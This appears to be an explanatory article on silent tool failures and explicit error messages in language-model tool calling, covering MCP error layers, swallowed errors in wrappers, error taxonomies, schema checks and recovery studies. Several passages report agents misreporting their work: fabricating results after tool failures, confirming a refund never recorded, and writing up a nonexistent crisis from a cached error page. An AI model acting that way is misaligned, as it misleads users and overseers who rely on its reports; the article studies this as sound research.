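# Silent Tool Failures and Explicit Error Messages in Language Model Tool Use

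## How a model calls a tool and how a failure is reported

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers give it tools so that it can look up a bank balance, query a database or move a robot arm. A tool is a program that takes a request from the model and sends back a result. A *tool call* is one such request, written in a fixed structure so that a program can execute it. AI agents, systems where a model works through a task over many steps, now do much of their work through tool calls.

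When a tool call fails, the model may get an error message, or it may get a normal-looking result that is wrong, incomplete or useless. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) calls the second kind of failure "silent" and points out that most earlier methods for recovering from tool errors assumed that an error would come with an explicit signal.

### One tool call, step by step

In an invented catalogue of 400 records, 120 meet condition A, and 30 of those also meet condition B. A user asks a model how many records meet both conditions. The model can only get the right answer, 30, from a tool that counts records.

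The application first gives the model a list of the tools it can use. Many applications get this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. In the current version, according to the MCP *Tools* (2026) page, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters the tool accepts and their types. The catalogue tool might have the name `count_records` and one parameter for each filter. The model does not get the tool's code, so it depends on the description being right. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the company's systems insert these definitions into the instructions at the start of the model's input, where they take up space like any other text.

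If the question requires a tool, the model writes a request instead of an answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the documentation for the Claude models, the request contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. For the catalogue, the input would be the two conditions. At this point the model has only written text and stopped, and nothing has happened outside it.

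The software around the model, known as the harness, then runs the request. If the tool sits on an MCP server, the harness sends the server a message with the tool's name and the input. The server often has to pass the request on to another system, such as a company's web service, through an interface called an API. When the answer comes back, the harness puts it into a new message, labels it with the identifier of the original request, and sends the conversation to the model again. The model then either answers the user or makes another tool call.

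The model's only information about what the tool did is the reply that the harness puts into its context, which is the text available to the model when it writes the next word. The reply has a *status*, which reports whether the call worked, and a *payload*, which is the content the tool returned. In the MCP specification's example of a weather tool, the payload is a line of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies for New York, and the status is an error flag set to false.

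### Where a reply can report a failure

In practice "the status" is several reports at different levels, and they can disagree.

The outermost level is the network. Programs on the web usually exchange messages through HTTP, in which every response starts with a numeric status code. 200 means OK, 400 means the request was faulty, and 500 means the server broke down. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules, which cover MCP traffic over the web, an ordinary tool call gets a 200, while a request for an operation the server does not support gets a 404. Machines between the client and the server, such as proxies and load balancers, can reject a faulty message with an HTTP error and no further explanation. The harness receives these codes, and the model receives them only if the harness passes them on.

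The HTTP response contains a message in MCP's own format, which holds either a result or an error. An error at this level is called a protocol error. It means either that the request itself was faulty, for example because the tool does not exist or the message lacks a required part, or that the server had an error. The specification allows harnesses to show protocol errors to the model but does not recommend it, because a model is less likely to be able to fix them. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page, written for programmers who build servers in TypeScript, however, describes protocol errors as something the model never sees. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) assigns no error code to failures on the caller's side, such as a timeout in the harness's software library, so what the model receives after one depends on the harness.

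Most failures that a model could do something about should be reported in the tool result itself. When an MCP tool fails, the server sets the result's `isError` flag to true and explains the failure in the text. In the specification's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past and gives today's date so that the model can try again. Harnesses should pass these errors to the model. MCP's developers decided to count invalid inputs as tool errors rather than protocol errors because a model that gets the validation message in its context can correct the parameters and repeat the call (Model Context Protocol, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*). Anthropic's interface has a nearly identical flag, `is_error`. In the documentation's example, a weather service is down, the harness returns the text of the connection error with the flag set, and Claude tells the user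 that it could not retrieve the weather.

According to the documentation of the Model Context Protocol's Kotlin library, the `isError` flag defaults to false, which means that the call worked. A programmer who forgets to set it when a tool fails therefore reports a success. Even when the flag is set to true, the result is still sent as a completed result inside a 200 response, so a log of network codes would not show the failure.

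Lastly, the failure may appear only as text in the payload. According to OpenAI's guide, a tool's output is typically a string in any format the developer chooses, such as JSON (a common text format for structured data), error codes or plain text, and the model interprets it as needed. An error code in such a string is ordinary text, so the model has to recognise that it signals a failure.

### How an error gets lost on the way

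A *wrapper* usually sits between the model and the service that holds the data. This code translates the model's request into the form the service expects and translates the answer back. Errors can easily get lost in the wrapper.

MCP's TypeScript library has a safety net for this. If the wrapper's code breaks off with an error, the library catches it and turns it into a result with `isError` set to true and the error message as its text. But the safety net only works on errors that reach it. Many programmers would write a search function for the catalogue something like this:

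```
try:
    return catalogue.search(filters)
except ServerError:
    return []
```

The last two lines return an empty list if the server fails. There are good reasons to write this. On a web page, for example, an empty panel is better than a crash. But suppose the catalogue's server breaks down and reports the failure in the standard way, with a 500. The wrapper catches the error and returns an empty list instead of passing the error on. Because the function finished normally, the library packs the list into an ordinary result and leaves the error flag at false. The MCP server sends this to the harness with a 200. The model receives a successful search result with no records, and would naturally tell the user that nothing in the catalogue meets both conditions.

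MCP lets a tool declare an output schema, and harnesses should check structured results against it, but that check would not help here because an empty list is a valid list. An empty result is not suspicious in itself either, since many searches correctly return nothing. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for people at the level "vp" in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned zero, because the service did not use that term. Both replies had status 200 and no error field. An empty result can therefore mean that no records match or that the service could not interpret the query, and a wrapper like the one above adds the possibility that the search never ran.

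In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biology resources that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand and traced 52 to the underlying API and 25 to the wrapper. Swallowed errors seem to have been a small part of the total. Missing data or fields came up 38 times, and faulty error handling or false declarations of success only 4 times. They chose resources whose documentation already pointed to possible failures, so the counts are a guide to where failures arise but give little indication of how often they occur. MCP servers can also fail without raising an error. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) covers 833 confirmed faults from 473 server projects, and its opening example is a setting that the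 server accepts but does not enforce.

### One mistake, two replies

That last fault is close to what goes wrong in the catalogue. Suppose the tool's documentation gives the second filter a slightly wrong name, `cond_b`, where the service expects `condition_b`. The model follows the documentation and sends the wrong name. A strict service rejects the request. A lenient one ignores the filter it does not recognise, counts the records that meet condition A alone, and returns 120. Here are both replies at each level, next to the reply that a correct request would have produced:

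| Level | Correct reply | Reply with an error message | Reply with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network status | 200 OK | 200 OK | 200 OK |
| Protocol message | result | result | result |
| Error flag | false | true | false |
| Payload | 30 | Unknown filter "cond_b". Valid filters: condition_a, condition_b | 120 |

The error message shows the model that the call failed, gives the reason, and supplies the right name. The reply with the wrong count differs from the correct reply in only one number, and the model cannot determine from that reply alone that the number should have been 30.

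The example follows a pattern in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026), whose tests also use a catalogue of 400 records and filters that a server ignores. Dip and colleagues also sent plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten answered at least one wrong name with status 200, no warning and the count for the unfiltered collection. The other five rejected unknown parameters with an error. The reply an agent gets after misspelling a filter name therefore depends on how the service's developers chose to handle unknown parameters, probably without agents in mind.

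An *explicit error* is a failure that the tool reports in its reply, through a status code, an error flag or a message. A *silent failure* is a reply that looks successful but is wrong or incomplete, or does not answer the request. Explicit errors are also called "loud" or "signalled", and silent failures are also called "quiet", "implicit" or "unsignalled". Both definitions apply whether the fault began in the model's request, in background information such as the documentation, or in the tool itself.

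They also leave out how serious the fault is. A serious fault, such as a fire in a data centre, can produce explicit errors, and a silent failure can be harmless. A user who only wants to know whether at least ten records meet both conditions gets the right answer from 120 as well as from 30. Sun and colleagues treat severity separately and measure it by its effect on the task. In their notation, *o* is the tool's output, *o\** is the output it should have given, and *d*(*o*, *o\**) is the distance between them. The error needs attention only if that distance is larger than a threshold ε, beyond which the final answer gets worse. For a user who wants an exact count, the distance between 120 and 30 is well above ε.

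The line between explicit and silent failures is not always sharp. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) classifies a failure as signalled if the reply's status field reports it, and unsignalled if that field has a success value. Some fairly conspicuous failures therefore count as unsignalled, such as a reply with the status "ok" and the text "[REDACTED]" where an account balance should be. A program that checks the status would treat that reply as successful, though a careful reader of the payload would notice that the value is missing. The 120 has no such visible sign of failure. If the payload instead contained the sentence "the catalogue server did not respond", it would make more sense to count the reply as an explicit error, whatever the status field contains.

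*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses "silent failure" differently, to describe an agent that confidently reports a specific result it never obtained after a tool fails. A silent failure in the tool's reply may lead to this behaviour, but an agent that gets the 120 and passes it on is accurately repeating a wrong number, not inventing one.

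## Where errors come from and whether they are announced

The wrong count of 120 came from a wrong filter name in the documentation. With correct documentation, the model might still have misspelt the filter, or sent a correct request to a service with a bug in its second filter. In each case, the model would have received the same count of 120 with the same successful status.

Sun and colleagues sort errors by whether they come from the input to the tool, the context, or the tool itself. An error's source is distinct from whether the reply announces it, but they suggest that the two are linked, since input errors often come with an error message while most tool failures are silent. This describes some tools well but not others.

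### Input, context and tool

The task *x* is the user's question. The model uses it to write a tool input *i*, here a request with two filters. The context *c* is the other information available during the task, such as the tool's documentation, earlier error messages and a record of previous actions. The tool *t* turns the input into an output *o*, which the model uses to write its final answer *ŷ*. A star marks the ideal value, so *o\** is 30 and *i\** is a request with both filters named correctly.

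An input error is a mistake in *i*, such as a syntax error in code or a search query that is too vague. A context error is missing or wrong information in *c*. The paper's example is a household robot that has to look for an object before it has opened the cupboards. In a tool error, the tool fails even though the input and context are correct. For example, a search service may have an incomplete database, or a robot's grasping routine may not be precise enough. Many newer tools are themselves trained models, so they will make some mistakes even with perfect inputs.

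These categories overlap. When a model copies a wrong filter name from the documentation, both the context and the request are wrong. It seems best to assign the error to the earliest part that was wrong, so this is a context error, while a misspelling of a correctly documented name is an input error. Sun and colleagues' appendix of real-world errors does not always follow that rule. It lists the use of deprecated functions, which newer software versions no longer support properly, under tool input, even though a model may well call them because its information is out of date.

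The source of an error also depends on which tool call one looks at. In another of the paper's examples, a robot's object detector labels a tomato as an apple and passes the label to the program that plans the robot's next action. The wrong label is a tool error in the call to the detector and an input error in the call to the planner.

### How wrong an output has to be

Sun and colleagues' threshold ε separates wrong outputs that harm the task from those that do not. They write it as

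```
d(o, o*) > ε   ⇒   s(ŷ | o) < s(ŷ | o*)
```

Here *s* is the score on the task, and *d* is again the distance between the actual and the ideal output. *d* is hard to choose. For the user who only wants to know whether at least ten records meet both conditions, a count of 120 gives the right answer and a count of 5 gives the wrong one. But if *d* is the ordinary difference between two numbers, 120 is 90 away from the true count of 30, while 5 is only 25 away. No value of ε separates the two correctly, because the harmful mistake is the smaller one. *d* has to measure how much the output's meaning for the task has changed.

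Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a realistic example in *RITE*, a benchmark that plants wrong values in the work of e-commerce agents. Average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds lead to the same result because both are above a cut-off of 60. If the true figure were 64, a wrong figure of 55 would change the result, even though it is closer to 64 than 77 is. To account for this, they asked a language model whether each wrong value would lead to a different business conclusion, and it judged that 146 of the 167 would.

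The threshold also depends on information the tool does not have. The catalogue service receives only two filters, which do not show whether the user wants an exact count or a rough one. Although its developers can make it reject requests that break a rule, they cannot make it report only the mistakes that matter to this user.

### When two errors cancel

Sun and colleagues state that the output is accurate "if and only if" the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool works correctly. Their formula makes a weaker claim:

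```
d(o, o*) < ε   ⇐   d(i, i*) < ε_i  and  d(c, c*) < ε_c  and  d(t, t*) < ε_t
```

Each part has its own threshold. If all three parts are close enough to ideal, the output is close enough as well. The formula does not cover the case where one part misses its threshold, but the text states that the task will then fail.

The weaker formula is correct because two errors can cancel. Suppose the model leaves out condition B, so that a working service would return 120, the number of records that meet A. Suppose also that the service is rebuilding its index, which so far holds only 30 of those records. The tool returns 30, which is the right answer even though both the input and the tool are wrong. When the rebuild finishes, the same request returns 120, and the repaired index looks like the cause of the problem.

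A single error can also have no effect. If the index lacked only records that fail condition A, a correct request would still return 30. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point about computer systems in general. Many errors never lead to a failure, because the system either never uses the faulty part or overwrites it first.

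Even the one-way formula depends on strict thresholds. `cond_b` is only five characters shorter than `condition_b`, but that difference changes the count from 30 to 120, so the threshold `ε_i` for filter names has to be zero. Small errors in several parts can also add up, so checking that each would be acceptable alone is not enough.

### Source and announcement combined

Each of the three sources can produce either kind of reply. The catalogue provides an example of all six combinations:

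| Where the error starts | Explicit error | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The model misspells a correctly documented filter. A strict service rejects the request. | The model makes the same mistake. A lenient service ignores the filter and returns 120. |
| Context | The service has renamed the filter, and the documentation still gives the old name. The service rejects it. | The service has started to include archived records, and the documentation does not mention this. The model sends a valid request and gets 45. |
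| Tool | The server takes too long to answer, and the reply reports a timeout. | The service searches last week's index, which lacks four new records, and returns 26. |

The timeout could also go in the context row, since Sun and colleagues describe network problems as "environmental failures" in their appendix. The tool row seems better because the request and the documentation were correct and the tool produced nothing usable.

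In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested how models respond to four deliberately introduced faults, which fit into three of the six cells. In the first, the tool rejects a parameter as unknown, as if someone had renamed it. In the second, the tool times out, and in the third, it is no longer available. In the fourth, the call succeeds but returns a corrupted value, such as a number off by 20 to 60 percent. Only this last fault is quiet, so the tests include no silent input or context errors. The timeout and the corrupted value make the fairest comparison between loud and quiet faults, because both are tool errors.

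### Why some errors come with a message

Sun and colleagues' generalisation is about frequencies, but they give no counts to support it. For input errors, they say that a malformed request typically triggers an error message, while a well-formed request with the wrong content can produce a wrong output that later steps use.

*Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025), an analysis of how models fill in tool parameters, describes a similar split for missing information. The call fails if the missing parameter is required, but if it is optional, the tool may return imprecise results. Even mistakes in the form of a call can produce no error message, as when research APIs ignored wrong filter names in Dip and colleagues' tests.

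The generalisation seems to come largely from comparing input errors in one kind of tool with tool errors in another. For calculators and code interpreters, which follow fixed rules and reject code that breaks them, the appendix lists syntax errors and incorrect content as input errors, and lists no errors in the tool itself. Most of the tool errors it lists come from trained models and robots.

Within one kind of tool, the source of an error makes less difference to whether the error is announced. A text-recognition system normally returns some text whether the photograph was blurry (an input error) or the system misread a sharp one (a tool error). An object detector returns labels whether the room was too dark or the detector confused two objects. A search engine returns results even when the query is ambiguous, its database is incomplete, or it has picked the wrong sense of a word. None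 of these errors would normally produce an error message.

Some robot tool errors are easy to report. When a gripper fails to hold an object, a sensor in the hand can report that the hand is empty. In the simulated household that Sun and colleagues used in their robot experiments, the software reports whether each action succeeded. A navigation routine that drives the robot into a chair can also trigger an error, but one that circles without making progress may not, because each movement succeeds.

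A tool can report an error only if it runs a check that catches it. A service can check a filter's name against a list, and an interpreter can check code against the language's grammar. But the service would need access to the user's question to detect that a correctly spelled filter is wrong for that question. Similarly, an object detector labeling things in a room would need a second source of information about the room to detect a wrong label.

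Checking the form of a tool's output usually takes much less work than checking whether it is true, so Sun and colleagues are probably right that most failures are silent when the tool is a trained model. It is harder to tell whether this holds for ordinary web services, because their failures also include timeouts, outages and exceeded usage limits, which usually produce error messages.

### Finer divisions of the source

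In *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Winston and Just (2025) surveyed the literature and analysed the published results of two systems: Gorilla, which writes calls to machine-learning models, and Chameleon, which answers questions by running a series of tools. They identified six root causes of failure. The model can select the wrong tool or none, construct the input badly, misread the output, or write its call in a format that the harness does not recognise. The set of tools may also lack one that the task needs, or a tool may be faulty.

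Some of these errors don't fit clearly into Sun and colleagues' scheme. If the catalogue returns 30 and the model reads it as 13, the input, context, tool and output are all correct, and the first mistake is in the final answer. If the harness does not recognise the call, no tool runs and there is no output to classify. Sun and colleagues do cover choosing the wrong tool, which they treat as a fault in *t*.

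Winston and Just also found that a system can hide its own failures. When Chameleon's tools produce no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, a built-in rule picks the first option. This rule produced 28% of Chameleon's correct answers. A developer who looked only at the score would count these answers as successes, although the tools had failed.

In their audit of ToolUniverse, Singh and colleagues divide the tool side further, because a "tool" in practice is a chain of programs. They distinguish seven locations where an error can arise. The underlying database may lack the information. The API may offer a database function only in part or not at all, and the wrapper may do the same with an API function. The last two locations are in the agent, which may be unable to use a good result or may misinterpret it. These distinctions are more useful to a developer than a single category for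 tool errors, since a field the wrapper leaves out is usually much easier to restore than one the database never had.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, argues against sorting errors by location. Wu studied 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system over eight weeks and first grouped them by the part that had failed, but dropped that scheme because the same mechanisms kept appearing in unrelated parts. For example, programmers had copied code that suppressed error messages into script after script, and an automatic search for that pattern could protect every script at once. Wu therefore sorts the incidents into five mechanisms: quirks of the operating environment, wrong design assumptions, swallowed or diluted errors, fabrication from polluted context, and omissions in operation. The evidence comes from one system, and Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents without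 independent annotators. Sorting by mechanism also suits someone who can inspect the whole system afterward. A model in the middle of a task usually cannot do that, and an error's source matters more than its mechanism when the model has to decide whether to change its request, look for better information or use a different tool.

### Competing definitions of a silent failure

Authors who agree that a silent failure lacks an error message disagree about what else it requires. Singh and colleagues require that the call appears successful, that the information it returns is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and that the downstream user or agent does not get adequate notice of the limitation. In one of their examples, an API returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent presents them as "the records".

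The third condition extends the definition beyond the tool's reply. If the reply had stated that it contained 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent had left this out of its answer, the agent would have been told about the limit but the user would not. It is a matter of judgement whether a limit that appears only in the documentation counts as adequate notice.

Zhang and colleagues count a tool failure as silent only if the wrong value is plausible, fits the tool's declared format, differs from the correct value in a way that matters to the task, and comes with no failure signal. They classify impossible or plainly out-of-range values as explicit failures.

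*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines explicit and implicit failures differently. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, classifies each failure as explicit or implicit, and as transient or permanent. Its example of an implicit failure is a negative stock count, which is impossible. If the catalogue of 400 records returned a count of 500, Zhang and colleagues would call the failure explicit, but Zhu and colleagues would call it implicit. Detection rates from the two kinds of test are hard to compare because an impossible number should be easier to notice than a plausible one.

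Zhang and colleagues also classify wrong values by their form. Some refer to the wrong thing: a neighbouring category, a category that is too broad or too narrow, or a similar but different entity. Others refer to the right thing but give an incorrect attribute, a number from a neighbouring range, a phrase with a subtly different business meaning, or an out-of-date fact. The researchers separately record whether the wrong value entered through a tool's output or through the input to a later tool. Their tests exclude out-of-date values because an agent without dated evidence cannot recognise them. The stale index in the table above is an error of this kind.

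Wu calls a failure silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. In one incident, a logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page in a cache. A language model then read the cache, wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened, and sent it to the user. The HTTP reply was an explicit error, since it carried an error code, but Wu counts the incident as a whole as silent.

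Other papers use "silent failure" to describe what the agent does. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applies it to agents that claim to have completed a task when the database shows otherwise, such as an airline agent that confirms a $686 refund that was never recorded. A tool may have clearly reported an error before the agent made such a claim. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies the term to insecure agent-written code that passes its tests. A "silent failure" rate from either paper therefore doesn't measure how often tools return wrong results without a warning.

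### Older terms from dependable computing

The distinction between announced and unannounced failures is much older than language models. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure "signaled" if a mechanism in the system detects it and sends a warning, and "unsignaled" otherwise. The mechanism can itself fail by missing a real failure or by raising a false alarm when the service is working. In their terms, the reply with 120 is an unsignaled content failure, since it arrives on time with the wrong content.

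They also separate errors from failures. An error is an incorrect state inside a system, and a failure occurs when the service it delivers is wrong. When the catalogue service returns 120, it has failed. For the agent as a whole, the 120 is an internal error, which becomes a failure only if it makes the answer to the user wrong.

"Silent failure" has a different meaning in this older vocabulary. It means that a system delivers no service at all, as when a computer in a network stops sending messages. A "fail-silent" system fails, to an acceptable extent, only by going quiet, which engineers can regard as a safety feature. A fail-silent catalogue service would stop answering instead of returning 120. The harness would wait until the call timed out and, if its developers had provided for this, send the model an explicit timeout error.

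## Errors in what the model sends to a tool

A request to a tool can be wrong in its form or in its content. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* gives an example of each, using a `region` parameter that takes an abbreviation and a user who asks about Australia. If the model enters "Australia", the request is malformed and the call fails. If it enters "US", the request is well-formed but is for the wrong country, and the tool can run normally.

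A request may be malformed, for example with broken syntax, a value of the wrong type, a missing required parameter or a parameter name that the tool doesn't have. A well-formed request may still have the wrong content, such as another record's identifier, an ambiguous search term or a quantity in the wrong unit. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, call the first kind "interface misuse" and the second "semantic misuse". They place "execution failures" between the two. These requests follow the tool's rules but cannot run, for example because they name a file that does not exist. A wrong identifier is therefore an execution failure if no record has it, and the tool can report that. If the identifier belongs to some other record, the request is semantic misuse, and the tool returns that record.

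*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how models handle tool-calling errors, instead separates wrong parameter names from wrong parameter values. Under this division, "Australia" and "US" are the same kind of error, although a program that doesn't know the question can catch only "Australia".

### What a schema can check

Schema validation compares a request with the tool's input schema before the tool runs. A schema for the catalogue tool might look like this:

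```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "condition_a": {"type": "boolean"},
    "condition_b": {"type": "boolean"}
  },
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A validator with this schema would reject the misnamed filter `cond_b` and the text "maybe" as a value for `condition_a`. Without the line about additional properties, `cond_b` would pass, because JSON Schema, the format used here, allows undeclared parameters unless the schema forbids them. Schemas can also require certain parameters, set numerical limits, or list the permitted values in an enumeration, or enum.

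The validator has access to the request and the schema but not to the user's question. If the model leaves out condition B, the request contains only `condition_a` and is still valid. The validator can also miss errors in units. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) includes a test scenario in which a call to fill a fuel tank gives the amount as the text "40 gallons" where the tool needs a number. A type check catches this error, but it would accept the number 40 even if the user wanted 40 litres and the tool measured in gallons.

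Sigdel and Baral gave a model the same rules either in ordinary prose or as a schema. The schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse. This is what one would expect, but the evidence is weak because the study was a small pilot with one 0.5-billion-parameter model, which solved none of the tasks under any condition.

A language model can also check the content. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for refining tool calls, does this after the type check. Its validator uses the parameter descriptions to find values that break a described format or fall outside a sensible range, such as an interest rate above 1. This covers rules stated only in prose. But the validator still works mainly from the call and the schema, so it would have no basis for rejecting "US".

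### From an error message to a repaired call

In the catalogue example, the documentation gives the wrong filter name and the model sends this request:

```
count_records {"condition_a": true, "cond_b": true}
```

A strict service sets the error flag and replies: `Unknown filter "cond_b". Valid filters: condition_a, condition_b`. The flag tells the model that the call failed, so there is no count to report. The message names the faulty argument, so the model can leave `condition_a` alone. Finally, the list gives the names the service would accept. Only one of them is unused, and it closely resembles the rejected name, so the model can send:

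```
count_records {"condition_a": true, "condition_b": true}
```

The service returns 30. If the message had only been "Invalid request", it would not have shown whether the problem was a name or a value. If the message had named `cond_b` without listing the alternatives, the model would have had to guess, and rereading the documentation would only have turned up the same wrong name.

Real services differ a lot in how much detail their error messages give. Li and colleagues sent altered requests to commercial services through a gateway that checked them against a schema. The gateway rejected 113 requests, and each time it named the parameter and listed its legal values. The services behind it rejected another 14 with only the message "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

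Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, tested which parts of a message help. Two models played 50 small text-adventure games, in which they wrote a plan of up to four commands and a program checked it. Each model had four attempts per game. After a rejected plan, the feedback took one of four forms:

| Feedback | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
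|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Position and text of the faulty command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus valid commands, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| The same, plus valid commands, in labelled fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Naming the faulty command added little, perhaps because the original message already gave its position. Using labelled fields instead of prose made almost no difference to the number of wins.

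In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The feedback listed 12 valid commands. The model replaced the faulty command with one that examined the chest, copied the exact wording for taking the spork from the list, and won. In a game this small, a list of 12 commands reveals much of the solution. A list of valid filter names would help similarly, but no such list exists for a free-text search query.

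### How much the wording matters

Xu and Wu got a very different result with newer models. They took 168 scenarios from a standard tool-calling benchmark, made one call fail in each, and gave five OpenAI models from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra six versions of the error text. The least informative version was "Operation failed." When the fault was in the call itself, the wording hardly mattered:

| Fault in the call | Recovery with "Operation failed." | Recovery with the five other texts |
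|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79–82% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 86–88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81–82% |
| Identifier that no record has | 98% | 97–99% |

The likely explanation is that these models could find the mistake by themselves. They had access to their own call, and an entry like "40 gallons" in a numeric field is easy to spot once it is clear that the call failed. The researchers had also planted the errors in calls that were otherwise correct, so the models did not have to correct a misunderstanding of their own. In the text adventures, by contrast, the models often had no way to work out which commands the game would accept. Detail in an error message seems to help mainly when the model cannot get the information elsewhere, as with the catalogue's wrong documentation.

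Results from programming are mixed on whether more detailed error messages help. Xu and Wu report that Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026), in *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, found lower repair rates after removing detail from type-error messages. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, cite work on agents that write database queries, where raw database errors did about as well as more detailed feedback. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that models repaired about 77% of errors involving an undefined name, 66% of syntax errors, and 45% of cases where the code ran but produced the wrong output. The messages may explain part of this gap, since an undefined-name error points to the fix and a failed test mostly shows that something is wrong, but wrong logic is probably also harder to fix than a wrong name.

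An error message's location can matter as much as its content. Woo and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters on errors that named the value to change, such as "old_string must not be empty". Five of the six corrected the call in only 2 to 80% of cases when the error was in the tool result, where harnesses normally put it. When the researchers removed the failed exchange and restated the error in a note in the user's message, the same five almost always acted correctly. A good message may therefore do little for a smaller model that gives little weight to tool results.

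Older models often failed to recover. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o recovered from 17% to 54% of its errors, depending on the benchmark. Developers can train models to recover more often. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) describes how to make training examples by corrupting the arguments of a correct call, then adding an error reply with the code `INVALID_PARAMETERS`, a short reflection on what was wrong, and the original correct call.

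### When a message misleads

An error message can also make recovery less likely. Xu and Wu collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 included a suggested next step, and half of those suggestions depended on information about the caller that the server could not have. For credential errors, 62 of the 67 suggestions were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. Those suggestions are reasonable for a programmer, but many agents can only call tools.

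In the experiment, the login to a service had expired. The models had a login tool and had used the right credentials earlier in the conversation. When the error message gave only the cause, they recovered in 82% of trials. When it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they could not do, recovery fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in its generation, fell from 75% to 6%, while the older GPT-5.5 fell from 76% to 58%. In most of its failures, Astra left the repair to the user. Xu and Wu suggest that newer models take written instructions more literally. Average recovery rose to 84% when the command was replaced with the name of the login tool, and returned to 82% when the instruction was deleted before the model read it.

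When a call hit a usage limit and the error message was "Operation failed.", the models recovered in 59% of trials, usually by repeating the call. They recovered in only 6% when the message accurately said that a limit had been reached and advised "Wait before retrying.", because most of them stopped. A message that told them to wait a few seconds and then named the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%. The test environment didn't enforce any wait, so an immediate retry always worked. Under a real usage limit, an immediate retry might well fail, which would make the vague message less effective.

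### Malformed requests that return a result

All of this assumes that the model gets an error message. In the survey by Dip and colleagues, 10 of the 15 public research APIs ignored at least one wrong filter name and returned the unfiltered count instead of an error.

The worst overcount was in ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. That is 691 times too large, and an attentive user might notice it. iNaturalist, which collects sightings of plants and animals, returned a plausible 18,185 instead of 11,212.

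The researchers could test two other mistakes on 14 of the APIs. When they asked for more records per page than the API allowed, six returned a shorter page with status 200 and no error, so an agent that counts the records on the page would get too low a number. When they put a typo in the value of a valid filter, such as a misspelt year, three APIs dropped the filter and returned the unfiltered count. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one of the three faults. The eleventh was ClinicalTrials.gov, which rejected wrong names and values but cut pages short.

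The figure of three depends on how failure is defined. Five other APIs searched for the misspelt value as given and usually returned no results. Dip and colleagues count this as correct behaviour, since nothing matches a year that does not exist. Li and colleagues classify an empty result as a silent failure if the correctly written value would have returned records. By their rule, up to eight of the 14 APIs would have failed this test.

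Dip and colleagues gave seven open models documentation with one wrong filter name for nine of the APIs. The models answered 3.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.1% when the documentation was right. Calling the APIs through a strict parameter schema raised accuracy from 3.5% to 66.3%. A check in the researchers' SilentGuard harness, which rejected unknown names and listed the allowed ones, raised it from 3.5% to 70.8%. The check turned a silent failure into an explicit error, and the models could usually then correct the call.

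Checking parameter names does not catch every error. Some APIs take filters inside a single search string, which a schema treats as ordinary text. For example, the gene database of NCBI, the US biotechnology centre, uses filters such as `human[orgn]`. A correctly named parameter can also have a badly formatted value. When the documentation for iNaturalist gave dates as day, month and year, a format the service ignores, every answer was wrong even with the name check.

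### Rules written only in prose

A schema could catch the date error if it specified the date format, but many schemas leave such rules out. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint beyond the basic type that a program could check. In 40.1% of the API descriptions, at least one rule appeared in the prose but not in the schema.

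They then sent 219 altered values to services from 27 vendors. Excluding values that a service interpreted correctly anyway, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule written only in prose failed silently. In one case, a company-size filter expected "51,200" and received "51-200". The service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size filter, instead of 28,417.

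The difference between the 111 explicit errors and the 44 silent failures is partly a result of the set-up. The gateway's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor, so those errors are little evidence of how careful the vendors are. The 44 silent failures are better evidence because they show how vendors' own software handled bad values that nothing else had stopped.

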